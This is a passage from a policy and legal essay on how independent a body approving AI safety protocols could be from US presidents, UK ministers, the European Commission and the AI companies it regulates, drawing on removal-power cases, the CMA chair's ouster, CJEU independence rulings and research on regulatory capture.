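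Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the president now controls all the wide power Congress had given the commissions to make rules and decide cases. If Congress tried to take some of that power back, a president could veto the bill, and an override needs two-thirds of each house. A president who wanted to keep control of an AI commission's approvals could likewise veto any safeguards against political pressure that Congress tried to add later, so Congress would need to include them in the original act.

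Gorsuch also wants the Court to be stricter when Congress delegates power in vague terms. A statute that required a commission to approve any "adequate" protocol would invite a challenge on those grounds. Congress could reduce the risk by naming the dangers a protocol must cover and the kinds of evidence a developer must supply.

### White House review of commissions' rules

Trump had increased his control over commissions well before the ruling. Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required them to submit significant draft rules to the White House office that already reviewed executive agencies' rules. Earlier presidents had generally exempted commissions from this review. The order also let the president's budget director adjust how commissions spent their money, and it required officials throughout the executive branch to follow the president's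 and attorney general's legal interpretations.

The review covers rules, and an approval of one company's protocol would not normally be a rule. The White House could not have used the review to hold up a single model, but it could have rewritten the criteria that the commission applied to every model. The clause on legal interpretation might go further, because an attorney general could declare what "adequate safeguards" meant while a particular application was pending.

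Until June 2026, a commissioner could have defied the order and argued in court that defiance was not one of the three statutory grounds for dismissal. The ruling removed that defence, so commissioners who defy the order now risk dismissal.

### How long a president has to wait

Suppose an AI commission has five seats and five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A new president who cannot dismiss members fills one seat a year and gets a majority only in the third year, while a president who can dismiss them may empty all five seats on the first day.

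More generally, if a commission has n seats and terms of T years, a seat opens every T/n years. For an odd number of seats, a majority is (n + 1)/2, so the longest wait is:

(n + 1)/2 × T/n

The wait is up to one interval shorter if the first term ends soon after the inauguration. The table assumes that terms are evenly spaced, no member leaves early and the Senate confirms every nominee immediately. The Federal Reserve's number of seats and term length come from Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

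| Body | A seat opens every | Wait for a majority without dismissals | Can the president now dismiss members at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission with 5 seats and 5-year terms | 1 year | 2 to 3 years | Almost certainly |
| FTC, with 5 seats and 7-year terms | 1.4 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years | Yes |
| Federal Reserve Board, with 7 seats and 14-year terms | 2 years | 6 to 8 years | No |

The actual wait is often shorter because commissioners leave early, as Khan did. A protected AI commission would still have kept a majority of earlier appointees for about half of a president's first term. That period could span several generations of frontier models, because they change so quickly.

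The power to dismiss officials also influences their decisions when nobody uses it. In the Federal Reserve case, Roberts wrote that an easy pretext for removing a Fed governor would "surely weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote", according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. An AI commissioner about to refuse a popular company's protocol would feel the same pressure, and after *Slaughter* the president would not need a pretext.

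### What a commission would keep

The Court struck down one clause of the FTC's statute. It did not decide whether the rest stands without that clause, but in earlier cases it removed the invalid clause and kept the rest. Congress can presumably still require several members, party balance, Senate confirmation, a quorum and public votes.

Senate confirmation is probably the most useful of these. When the head of an ordinary agency leaves, a president can usually install an acting replacement, as happened at the US institute. But the federal law on temporary appointments excludes members of most independent commissions. A president could fire all the members of an AI commission in a day, but would need the Senate to confirm their replacements.

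Party balance is weaker because the usual cap on how many seats one party can hold does not require the president to fill the rest. At the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

A quorum rule can strengthen or weaken a commission's independence. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed a member, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. If developers needed approval to release a covered model, an AI commission without a quorum would block every release, and companies would press the president to nominate new members quickly. If the statute instead treated thirty days without a decision as approval, the releases could all go ahead, so that provision would matter more than the rule on dismissing members.

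Congress could also require at least one member from each party for a quorum, so that dismissing all of one party's members would stop the commission's work. The Court has not ruled on such a rule, and opponents of the rule would argue that it indirectly limits the president's power to remove members.

If commissioners vote publicly and give written reasons, a president can still dismiss one of them, but everyone can see what that commissioner had just decided. The Court did not rule on a statute that lets a president dismiss a commissioner for any reason but requires him to tell Congress the reason. That requirement would be easier to defend than a statute that allows dismissal only for listed faults.

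### Why the Federal Reserve was different

Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025. The head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of listing two homes as her main residence, before she joined the board, to get better mortgage terms, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* recounts. No president had fired a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

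The Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. According to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that analysed both rulings, "cause" must imply unfitness for the job, and before removing a governor, a president must provide some account of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The majority also held that Congress may protect the governors from removal without cause.

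The majority relied on history, holding that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, even though it is far more powerful than either bank was. Congress chartered those banks in 1791 and 1816, and they influenced monetary policy without being under a president's full control. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors, and a president could remove only five of the Second Bank's twenty-five directors.

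An AI commission has no comparable historical precedent. The nearest may be steamboat inspection. In 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, Congress had federal judges appoint inspectors to certify hulls and boilers, so the president did not choose the officials who approved a dangerous new technology. But the law came almost fifty years after the First Congress, it did not give the inspectors protected terms, and in 1852 Congress gave the senior inspecting posts to presidential appointees. A lawyer could cite the 1838 act to defend an AI commission, but it probably would not persuade the current Supreme Court.

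A supporter of an AI commission could instead argue from the purpose of independence. The founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians who might abuse it for short-term gain, and a similar concern applies to approvals for dangerous products. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority offered little besides history in reply. Kavanaugh added that doubt about the bank's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. That practical reason would also support an independent AI commission if investors someday cared as much about the independence of AI approvals, though the historical argument still would not.

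Congress could put AI approvals inside the Federal Reserve, but this might not protect them from presidential control. The Fed already has functions that the First and Second Banks of the United States lacked, such as seeking penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Supreme Court has not said how many more Congress could add. A future Court could protect the governors' decisions on interest rates and let the president control the rest. Executive Order 14215 already divides the Fed this way by exempting monetary policy but covering bank supervision. Giving the Fed this role would also draw the central bank into disputes about AI, which seems a large risk for an uncertain legal benefit.

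### An independent tester without the power to refuse

*Slaughter* leaves room for an independent agency that only investigates and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as an aid to lawmaking. The Government Accountability Office is an existing example. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a fifteen-year term.

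A testing body modeled on the Government Accountability Office could evaluate AI models and publish its results even if the White House disliked them, but it could not approve or refuse anything. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of the Accountability Office determine budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

The previous section suggested keeping the testers close to ministers and making the approving body independent. American law now favours the opposite arrangement, with independent testers and an approving body under the president. This design is weaker because the president could still get a bad protocol approved, but the public could compare the protocol with the test results. The main legal doubt is whether the testers could compel a developer to give them access to its models, or would have to rely on Congress's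 power to demand evidence.

### Protected civil servants and inferior officers

An inferior officer is an official who works under someone whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads, as Lawfare explains. Congress could use this rule to protect a panel of technical reviewers inside an AI agency from dismissal, even if the president could dismiss the agency's head.

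*Slaughter* does not address whether *Perkins* is still valid. The majority described a chain of dependence from the president down to the lowest officers, and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that his reasoning also applied to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

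The first civil service decision since the ruling went against the government. Mary Comans, a senior executive at the federal disaster agency, had sued over her dismissal. According to Lawfare, Judge Michael Nachmanoff relied on *Perkins* to reject the government's claim that Congress could not protect officers like her. He sits on a district court, so higher courts may disagree.

Even if the protection survives, the head of an AI agency could overturn the review panel's decisions, because the Court held in a 2021 case about patent judges that a senior presidential appointee must be able to review inferior officers' final decisions. If the statute required the panel to publish its finding first, the head would have to overturn it openly and explain why. Such a requirement would have helped in June 2026, when nobody published a technical finding on either the Anthropic order or its withdrawal.

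A president can also weaken staff protections without going to court. Civil service law exempts policy-making jobs from these protections, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands more positions into the exempt group. A statute on AI approvals would need to expressly exclude technical reviewers from that group.

### Specialist courts

The majority also declined to rule on removal protections for judges of specialist courts that Congress creates outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Tax Court judges serve fifteen-year terms, and a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the same grounds that once applied to FTC commissioners. Congress could try to set up a similar court for AI and have developers apply to it for approval.

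Calling a body a court would not be enough to protect its members from dismissal by the president. Roberts counted the FTC's own hearings as executive power. In December 2025 a federal appeals court had already upheld Trump's dismissal of members of the labor board and of the civil service board, which mostly hears civil servants' appeals (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Presidential Removal of MSPB and NLRB Members*, 2025). Sotomayor asked what makes the Tax Court different, and the majority left that question for another case.

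Judges are also poorly suited to approving protocols. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal over a radio licence because the lower court had been deciding whether a station should have a licence, which was an administrative task rather than a judicial one. Judges also have no staff to test models. They would be better suited to reviewing refusals quickly and checking whether an official who overruled the reviewers had followed the statute.

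Ordinary federal judges, who serve for life, could review approval decisions without any new exception to the president's power to remove officials. They can hear only real disputes, so someone would need the right to sue over a bad approval. A company that is refused approval has reason to sue, but the people whom an unsafe model might harm may not be able to show an injury in advance. Unless Congress dealt with that problem, court review would correct excessive caution more often than excessive leniency.

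### Private bodies under a public agency

The president cannot dismiss the directors of a private organization. The majority in *Slaughter* remarked that a charter from Congress does not make the Boy Scouts or Georgetown University part of the government. But Congress may give a private body only limited power over other people.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts have since allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps real control over the result.

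The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The SEC has to approve its rules and can review its penalties. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA wanted to expel, sued, arguing that FINRA was using government power without enough supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might be out of business by the time the review ended. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let the rest of FINRA's case against Alpine continue. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

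Refusing an AI protocol might raise the same problem. If a private body's refusal took effect immediately and a small developer ran out of money while waiting for a public agency to review it, a court could find that the private body had in practice made the final decision. The refusal might have to take effect only after the agency's review, which would then need a short deadline.

Litigation over horse racing shows how much control the public agency needs. Congress let a private authority write safety rules for racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). One appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks. The same court then accepted the rulemaking but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. The Supreme Court later upheld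 a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates the figures and the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions. Soon afterwards, in June 2025, it sent the horse racing cases back for reconsideration.

These cases put a designer in a bind after *Slaughter*. A private body is on safer legal ground when a public agency can overrule it, and the president now controls the agency. The body's staff and directors would still be out of his reach. To change a decision he would have to work through the agency, which would have to issue its own order and defend it in court. This gives about as much protection as a panel of inferior officers, without the doubt about *Perkins*. (Whether a FINRA-style body for AI would be independent of the developers who paid for it is a separate problem.)

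Congress also cannot avoid the limits by setting up a nominally private board whose members the government chooses. The board that oversees auditors is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members, and in the 2010 case the Court treated them as government officers.

### State bodies

*Slaughter* interprets the article of the Constitution that creates the presidency, so it does not apply to officials who carry out a state's own laws. Each state decides how much control its governor has over them. California's Public Utilities Commission has five members, whom the governor appoints for staggered six-year terms. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. A state could give an AI commission the same protection, which is stronger than FTC members ever had.

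Congress could not simply hand the federal job to such a commission. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme, partly because Congress could otherwise bypass the president by having states execute federal law. A state that volunteered would not be under orders, but the arrangement might still be open to the objection that it bypasses the president. It would be safer for the commission to enforce its own state's statute.

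A state commission could still affect companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though most of the farms are in other states. A large state might similarly bar developers from offering models to its residents without an approved protocol, and many developers would comply rather than give up the market. But a developer could sue, arguing that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighs its benefit, and it is unclear how courts would weigh the two for software.

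The main threat to a state commission comes from Congress, which can override state law by statute. Several states already have AI laws, and Congress has considered bills to displace them. A president acting alone can dismiss a federal commissioner, but overriding a state law takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A state body would also have no right to classified information. Its reviewers might have to judge whether a developer could keep a model safe from foreign spies without seeing what the intelligence agencies know about those spies.

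## What protection from ministers do British and EU law allow?

British law has no obstacle like *Slaughter* to an independent AI regulator. Parliament could create one whose head no minister could appoint, instruct or dismiss, and no British court could strike down the statute. But a later Parliament could repeal it by an ordinary majority, which most governments have. The European Union protects some regulators more firmly. Its treaties require data protection authorities to be independent, and its court has enforced that requirement against three governments. But the EU office that supervises frontier AI models is inside the European Commission and has no such protection.

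### What Parliament can give and take back

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's spending, has some of the strongest protection in British public life outside the courts. Under a 2011 act, the House of Commons votes on the appointment, and the prime minister must first agree on a candidate with the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by convention an opposition MP. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses can remove them sooner. The same act requires the chancellor to get the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee before appointing or dismissing the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. Parliament could give the same protections to the head of a body that approves AI safety protocols, although neither of these officials decides whether a company may release a product.

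A later Parliament can easily weaken such a body's protection from ministers, as it did with the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party funding. To keep ministers at a distance, the commission's founders had a committee chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons oversee it. Despite the commission's public objections, the Elections Act 2022 let ministers write a policy statement that the commission must take into account.

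Changing the law takes time, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, so a minister who disliked one pending AI approval could not repeal the regulator's protection soon enough to affect it. Statutory protection would work fairly well against a hurried intervention in a single case, but less well against a government determined to loosen approvals in general. However, most British regulators have weaker protection than the auditor, and ministers can influence them without passing an act.

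### The powers ministers usually keep

Ministers choose the chairs of most regulators, usually for a few years, and decide whether to reappoint them. A Commons committee may question the preferred candidate beforehand, but in most cases the minister can ignore its opinion. A chair who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid annoying the minister, even if the statute makes the chair hard to dismiss.

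Ministers can also give a regulator a strategic steer on its priorities, either as a request or under a statute. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the technology secretary issue a statement of priorities that Ofcom, the communications regulator, must take into account. In exceptional cases, the secretary can also direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice, for reasons such as national security or relations with another government. That power is probably the closest British precedent for ministerial control over an AI regulator's safety standards. If an AI statute included the same power, a minister could order the regulator to weaken a standard because the US government had complained about it.

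Many regulators must also consider economic growth when they use their powers. The Deregulation Act 2015 created this duty, and ministers can extend it to more regulators by order, as they did in 2024 for Ofcom and the energy and water regulators. If the duty applied to an AI approval body, a company whose release was delayed could cite it, just as it could cite the US institute's instruction to enhance innovation. Ministers could add the duty later unless the AI statute expressly exempted approval decisions.

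A government can also control a regulator through its budget, without criticizing it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and a government could weaken their work on it by freezing their budgets too.

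Finally, a government can propose to abolish a regulator. In March 2025 ministers announced that they would close the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees card and bank payment networks, and move its work to the Financial Conduct Authority. Parliament has to legislate for such a closure, but the announcement alone gives staff a reason to look for other jobs.

### The chair who did not share the mission

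The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition law. It has its own board and statutory powers, and ministers do not ordinarily decide its merger cases. But in January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, who had held the post since 2022.

Ministers had been pressing the CMA for several weeks. On Christmas Eve, the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote to the CMA and other regulators telling them to remove barriers to growth, according to Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025). The CMA replied on 13 January that it was "fully supportive" of the government's focus on growth, as the law firm Willkie recounts. It had also set up a council to advise it on growth and investment. *Steering the course*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that the CMA had already offered to consider a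 more flexible approach to the conditions it attaches to mergers.

Bokkerink left eight days after that reply. A written statement, UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), said that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had accepted his resignation. But The Global Legal Post's *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'* reports that Reynolds had asked him to step down, and the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* says that ministers ousted him. Because he resigned, as American commissioners generally did when asked, ministers never had to defend a dismissal in court.

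Ministers were open about their reasons. Chancellor Rachel Reeves said that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" and had recognized the need to make way for someone who shared the government's mission, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). Reynolds wanted regulators to make "pro-business decisions". Government sources told the BBC that the government wanted to send a signal about growth while both ministers were in Davos seeking investment.

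Bokkerink replied that competition itself promotes growth by letting businesses of any size succeed on merit. He warned against letting competition authorities become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", as Retail Week reports. He also defended the growth his approach fostered as "broad-based, lasting and tangible" (MLex, *Bokkerink says his approach provided 'lasting' growth, as he departs UK's CMA*, 2025). Some competition lawyers doubted that a new approach at the CMA would do much for a sluggish economy.

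The choice of replacement strengthened the warning about vested interests. The government's press release, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), announced that Doug Gurr would lead the authority "to support growth". Gurr had run Amazon's British business from 2016 to 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair*. Ministers had publicly removed a chair for not being pro-business enough and chosen a successor from an industry the authority regulates. However, Gurr had left Amazon more than four years earlier, and a former executive may understand technology markets well.

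The government then issued a strategic steer calling growth its "overriding national priority", and the CMA began a programme to work faster and more predictably, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*. Ministers later made Gurr the permanent chair. The Grocer reports that his review of the CMA's work led the government to consult on changing how the CMA operates.

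All this can reasonably be defended. The government had won an election seven months earlier on a promise of growth, and it explained its actions more openly than the White House did when it removed Collin Burns from the US institute. A chair also has more influence over a regulator's general direction than over its decisions in particular cases. At the CMA, independent panel members decided the in-depth merger inquiries, and none of these accounts describes a minister dictating the result of one.

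The case is still discouraging for anyone designing an AI regulator. The CMA had accepted the government's priority in writing, but its chair lost his post anyway. Officials at other regulators could reasonably conclude that ministers would judge them on results, such as whether a big merger went through. The CMA had recently delayed a merger between the mobile networks Vodafone and Three before approving it. If a body that approved AI protocols made only a few decisions a year, replacing its head after an unpopular refusal would look much like overturning the refusal, even if the minister described it differently.

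### An AI bill that has not arrived

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models. It also said it would put the UK institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. More than two years later, it had introduced no such bill (Rijo 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

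The most detailed recent proposal comes from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses and several parties. Its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for an AI bill and a new regulator. In the committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said he wanted "a single AI regulator" with the "teeth to ensure enforcement".

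Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes a proposed regulator that could test AI systems, require prior approval for high-risk uses, block a launch, order a product off the market and penalize companies that broke its codes. The committee would also put the UK institute on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing. The regulator would approve systems and their uses, but not necessarily a developer's safety protocol, though it could presumably ask for one as evidence.

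The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a "single, independent" body with a basis in statute, which would already be an improvement on the UK institute's position. But independence in Britain can mean anything from the auditor's ten-year term to the CMA chair's much weaker position. The new regulator's ability to refuse something a minister wanted would depend on who appointed its head, on what grounds a minister could dismiss that person, and who set its budget. Neither the committee's press release nor Mondaq's summary mentions any of these details.

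ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also uses "independent" loosely when it proposes turning the UK institute into "an independent AI regulator" under the science and technology ministry. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, is more precise. It wants a watchdog that is independent of both government and industry, adequately funded and accountable to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

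Other politicians oppose a single regulator or want ministers to keep the main decisions. In a House of Lords debate in June, the Conservative peer Lord Harper argued that existing regulators should apply general principles to AI and balance these against their duties on growth and innovation (speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) also doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Their objection is weaker for frontier models, because the tests for dangerous abilities are largely the same whatever field the customer works in.

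A Commons committee took a different view from the Joint Committee in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment or legal right to test one. But it concludes that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The approving body could still be independent if ministers only set the acceptable level of risk. If they also decided individual cases, British approvals would depend on ministers much as the American interventions of June 2026 depended on the president's officials.

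The government had until 14 November to answer the Joint Committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments. Backbenchers have introduced bills, including one on superintelligence mentioned in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

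### The office inside the Commission

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law on general-purpose AI models. The AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce the duties on companies that provide these models. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which it created by its own decision in January 2024 within its digital policy department.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Those that signed the EU's code of practice also send their safety protocols to the AI Office. They do not need its consent before a release, so the office has strong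 supervisory powers but is not an approving body.

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state's authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Those authorities mainly supervise AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications, while the Commission supervises the models on which those systems are built. The act has no matching clause for the Commission's AI Office, which examines frontier models.

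The EU treaties give the Commission general protection by requiring it to be completely independent and forbidding its members to take instructions from any government. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who may not take instructions from anyone and who can warn the Commission's AI Office about a dangerous model. These warnings make it harder for the Commission to claim that it did not know about a danger, but the Commission still decides how to respond.

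### Pressure on Brussels

Governments and companies have pressed the Commission fairly openly. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Two months later the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission criticizing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In June Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act, and in July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay.

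The Commission publicly rejected a pause, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. But in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. It explained that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true. The lobbying probably also contributed, but the timing alone is not enough to tell how much.

A competition case against Google is a closer comparison for a decision about one AI developer. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a planned fine on the company over its advertising business. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected because Washington had not yet cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed a fine of €2.95 billion a few days later, so if the reports are right, the pressure delayed the fine briefly but did not prevent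 it.

A foreign government can also put pressure on officials personally, and a fixed term does not protect them from that. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the German and French governments had openly supported. Merger control is a form of approval, so this is good evidence that Commission officials can refuse something powerful governments want. However, the commissioners in that case could rely on decades of merger law and court judgments, and the AI Office will not have a comparable body of law for some time.

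### What the court means by complete independence

The EU's Court of Justice has explained in unusual detail what independence requires of data protection authorities. Under EU law, they had to act with "complete independence", and in *Commission v Germany* (2010) the court decided what those words ruled out.

Germany's state governments supervised the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they checked, and that state supervision merely ensured that officials obeyed the law. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, recommended rejecting the case because the Commission had not proved that the supervision did any harm.

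The court disagreed. It held that complete independence excludes direct and indirect influence from outside the authority, including from the government. The Commission did not have to show that a state government had actually interfered. The risk of political influence was enough, because officials who know that a superior can overrule them may adjust their decisions in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". It also noted that a state government might want to favour companies important to the local economy. A government is just as likely to want to favour a successful AI developer.

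Germany objected that democracy requires ministers to answer for what officials do. The court replied that parliament or the government could still appoint an authority's leaders, that the legislature could define its powers and require it to report, and that courts could review its decisions. This is a good answer for technical judgements but a weaker one for value judgements about how much risk to accept.

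*Commission v Austria* (2012) dealt with an authority whose members were not bound by instructions but whose office was part of the Federal Chancellery, the Austrian head of government's department. Its managing member was a federal official with a superior in the civil service, its staff belonged to the Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. The court held that each of these arrangements was incompatible with complete independence. It accepted that an authority's funding could come through a ministry's budget, as long as this did not compromise the authority's decisions.

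*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, whose six-year term was due to end in September 2014. At the start of 2012, Hungary replaced his office with a new authority and appointed someone else to lead it. The court accepted that a country may reorganize its regulators, but said it must let the person in office finish the term, because a government could otherwise threaten any regulator with a reorganization. The judgment came more than two years after Jóri had lost his post.

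Under this standard, Bokkerink's departure would have raised serious doubts. A government that presses a regulator's head to leave early over a disagreement about strategy creates the incentive for prior compliance that worried the court. But the CMA is not a data protection authority, and since Brexit the court's rulings no longer bind the UK in this way.

### Would the AI Office pass?

The AI Office would clearly fail if the court applied the same test to it as a separate authority. The table compares the main requirements with the Office's position.

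| What the court required of data protection authorities | Position of the AI Office |
|---|---|
| No political superior able to influence decisions (Germany) | It prepares decisions that the Commission adopts |
| No civil service superior over the official in charge (Austria) | Its head is a Commission official within a larger department |
| Staff outside the government department (Austria) | Its staff work for the Commission |
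| A full term for the head, even during a reorganization (Hungary) | The AI Act gives its head no fixed term |

The Commission itself holds the powers, so it could argue that the table compares the wrong body. National governments can neither instruct its members nor recall them during their five-year terms. These rules protect against pressure from national governments but not against pressure from within the Commission, where the same commissioners who decide on a fine also negotiate trade deals and promote European industry. The German judgment concerned this kind of conflict, and the reported delay to Google's fine suggests that the conflict is real.

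A court is unlikely to apply the strict test to the AI Office. The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee the independence of data protection authorities but contain no similar rule for AI. Even Article 70, which requires national AI authorities to act independently, does not include the word "completely". A court might still interpret that requirement as giving substantial protection. In a 2016 case about Spain's telecoms regulator, the Court of Justice held that a merger of regulators did not by itself justify dismissing their leaders early. But the telecoms law in that case expressly limited dismissals, and Article 70 does not. The AI Act applies the data protection standard directly only to the authorities that oversee certain sensitive uses, such as AI in policing and border control.

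The European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, would come much closer to passing a test of political independence. The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years, and only the Court of Justice can remove the Supervisor early. EU legislators could give the head of a separate AI agency similar terms.

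EU lawmakers would have limited freedom to decide the powers of an agency that approved safety protocols. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to other bodies. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and left the agency little room for policy choices. An agency that approved safety protocols would therefore need detailed criteria, which are hard to write while methods for testing AI models remain unsettled. If the criteria were too vague, the agency might have to leave the final decision to the Commission.

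## Can an approving body be protected from the companies it regulates?

A fixed term protects an official from pressure by a minister, but it helps much less against a developer that holds the model and most of the evidence about it, and that might later hire the official. Most regulators have some version of this problem, but it would be severe for a body that approves AI safety protocols, because the body would deal with a handful of very rich companies and a single decision could be worth a fortune to one of them.

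### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture as an industry repeatedly bending regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This test is demanding because a critic has to show what the public interest required and that the companies caused the departure from it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, which may be a reason to abolish the regulator. When capture is weak, the regulation still does some good, which is a reason to repair the regulator.

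George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic explanation of regulatory capture. A few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each, so the firms usually get more of what they want. They may want weak rules, or strict ones that keep competitors out.

Two fears are common in the AI debate: that companies will win lenient approvals, and that they will win strict rules that keep out competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but a demanding test can make a model safer and also be too expensive for a small developer. One strict rule or one lenient approval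 is therefore weak evidence of capture. A pattern of decisions is stronger evidence, but outsiders can look for one only if the body publishes its reasons.

### Access, information and staff

A developer can influence its regulator without lobbying, because the regulator needs things that only the developer has. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Even METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from companies it works with. This doesn't make METR's results wrong, but an approving body that relied on developers in this way would hesitate to oppose them.

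A statute could give the body a right of access to the model and a budget for computing, but it is harder to guarantee that the body will understand the model. The company's engineers know which tests they tried and abandoned, while the body's staff see mainly what the company has written up. Companies can also swamp an agency with technical detail until hardly anyone else can follow the argument, as the law professor Wendy Wagner describes in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Limiting the length of submissions would help, as would using tests that the developer has never seen.

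Hiring is probably the hardest channel of company influence to close, because most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a developer or could. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners, who, like an approving body, grant or refuse applications from companies. The examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms where they might have hoped to work. As a result, the agency issued lower-quality patents, judged by how often later patents cited them.

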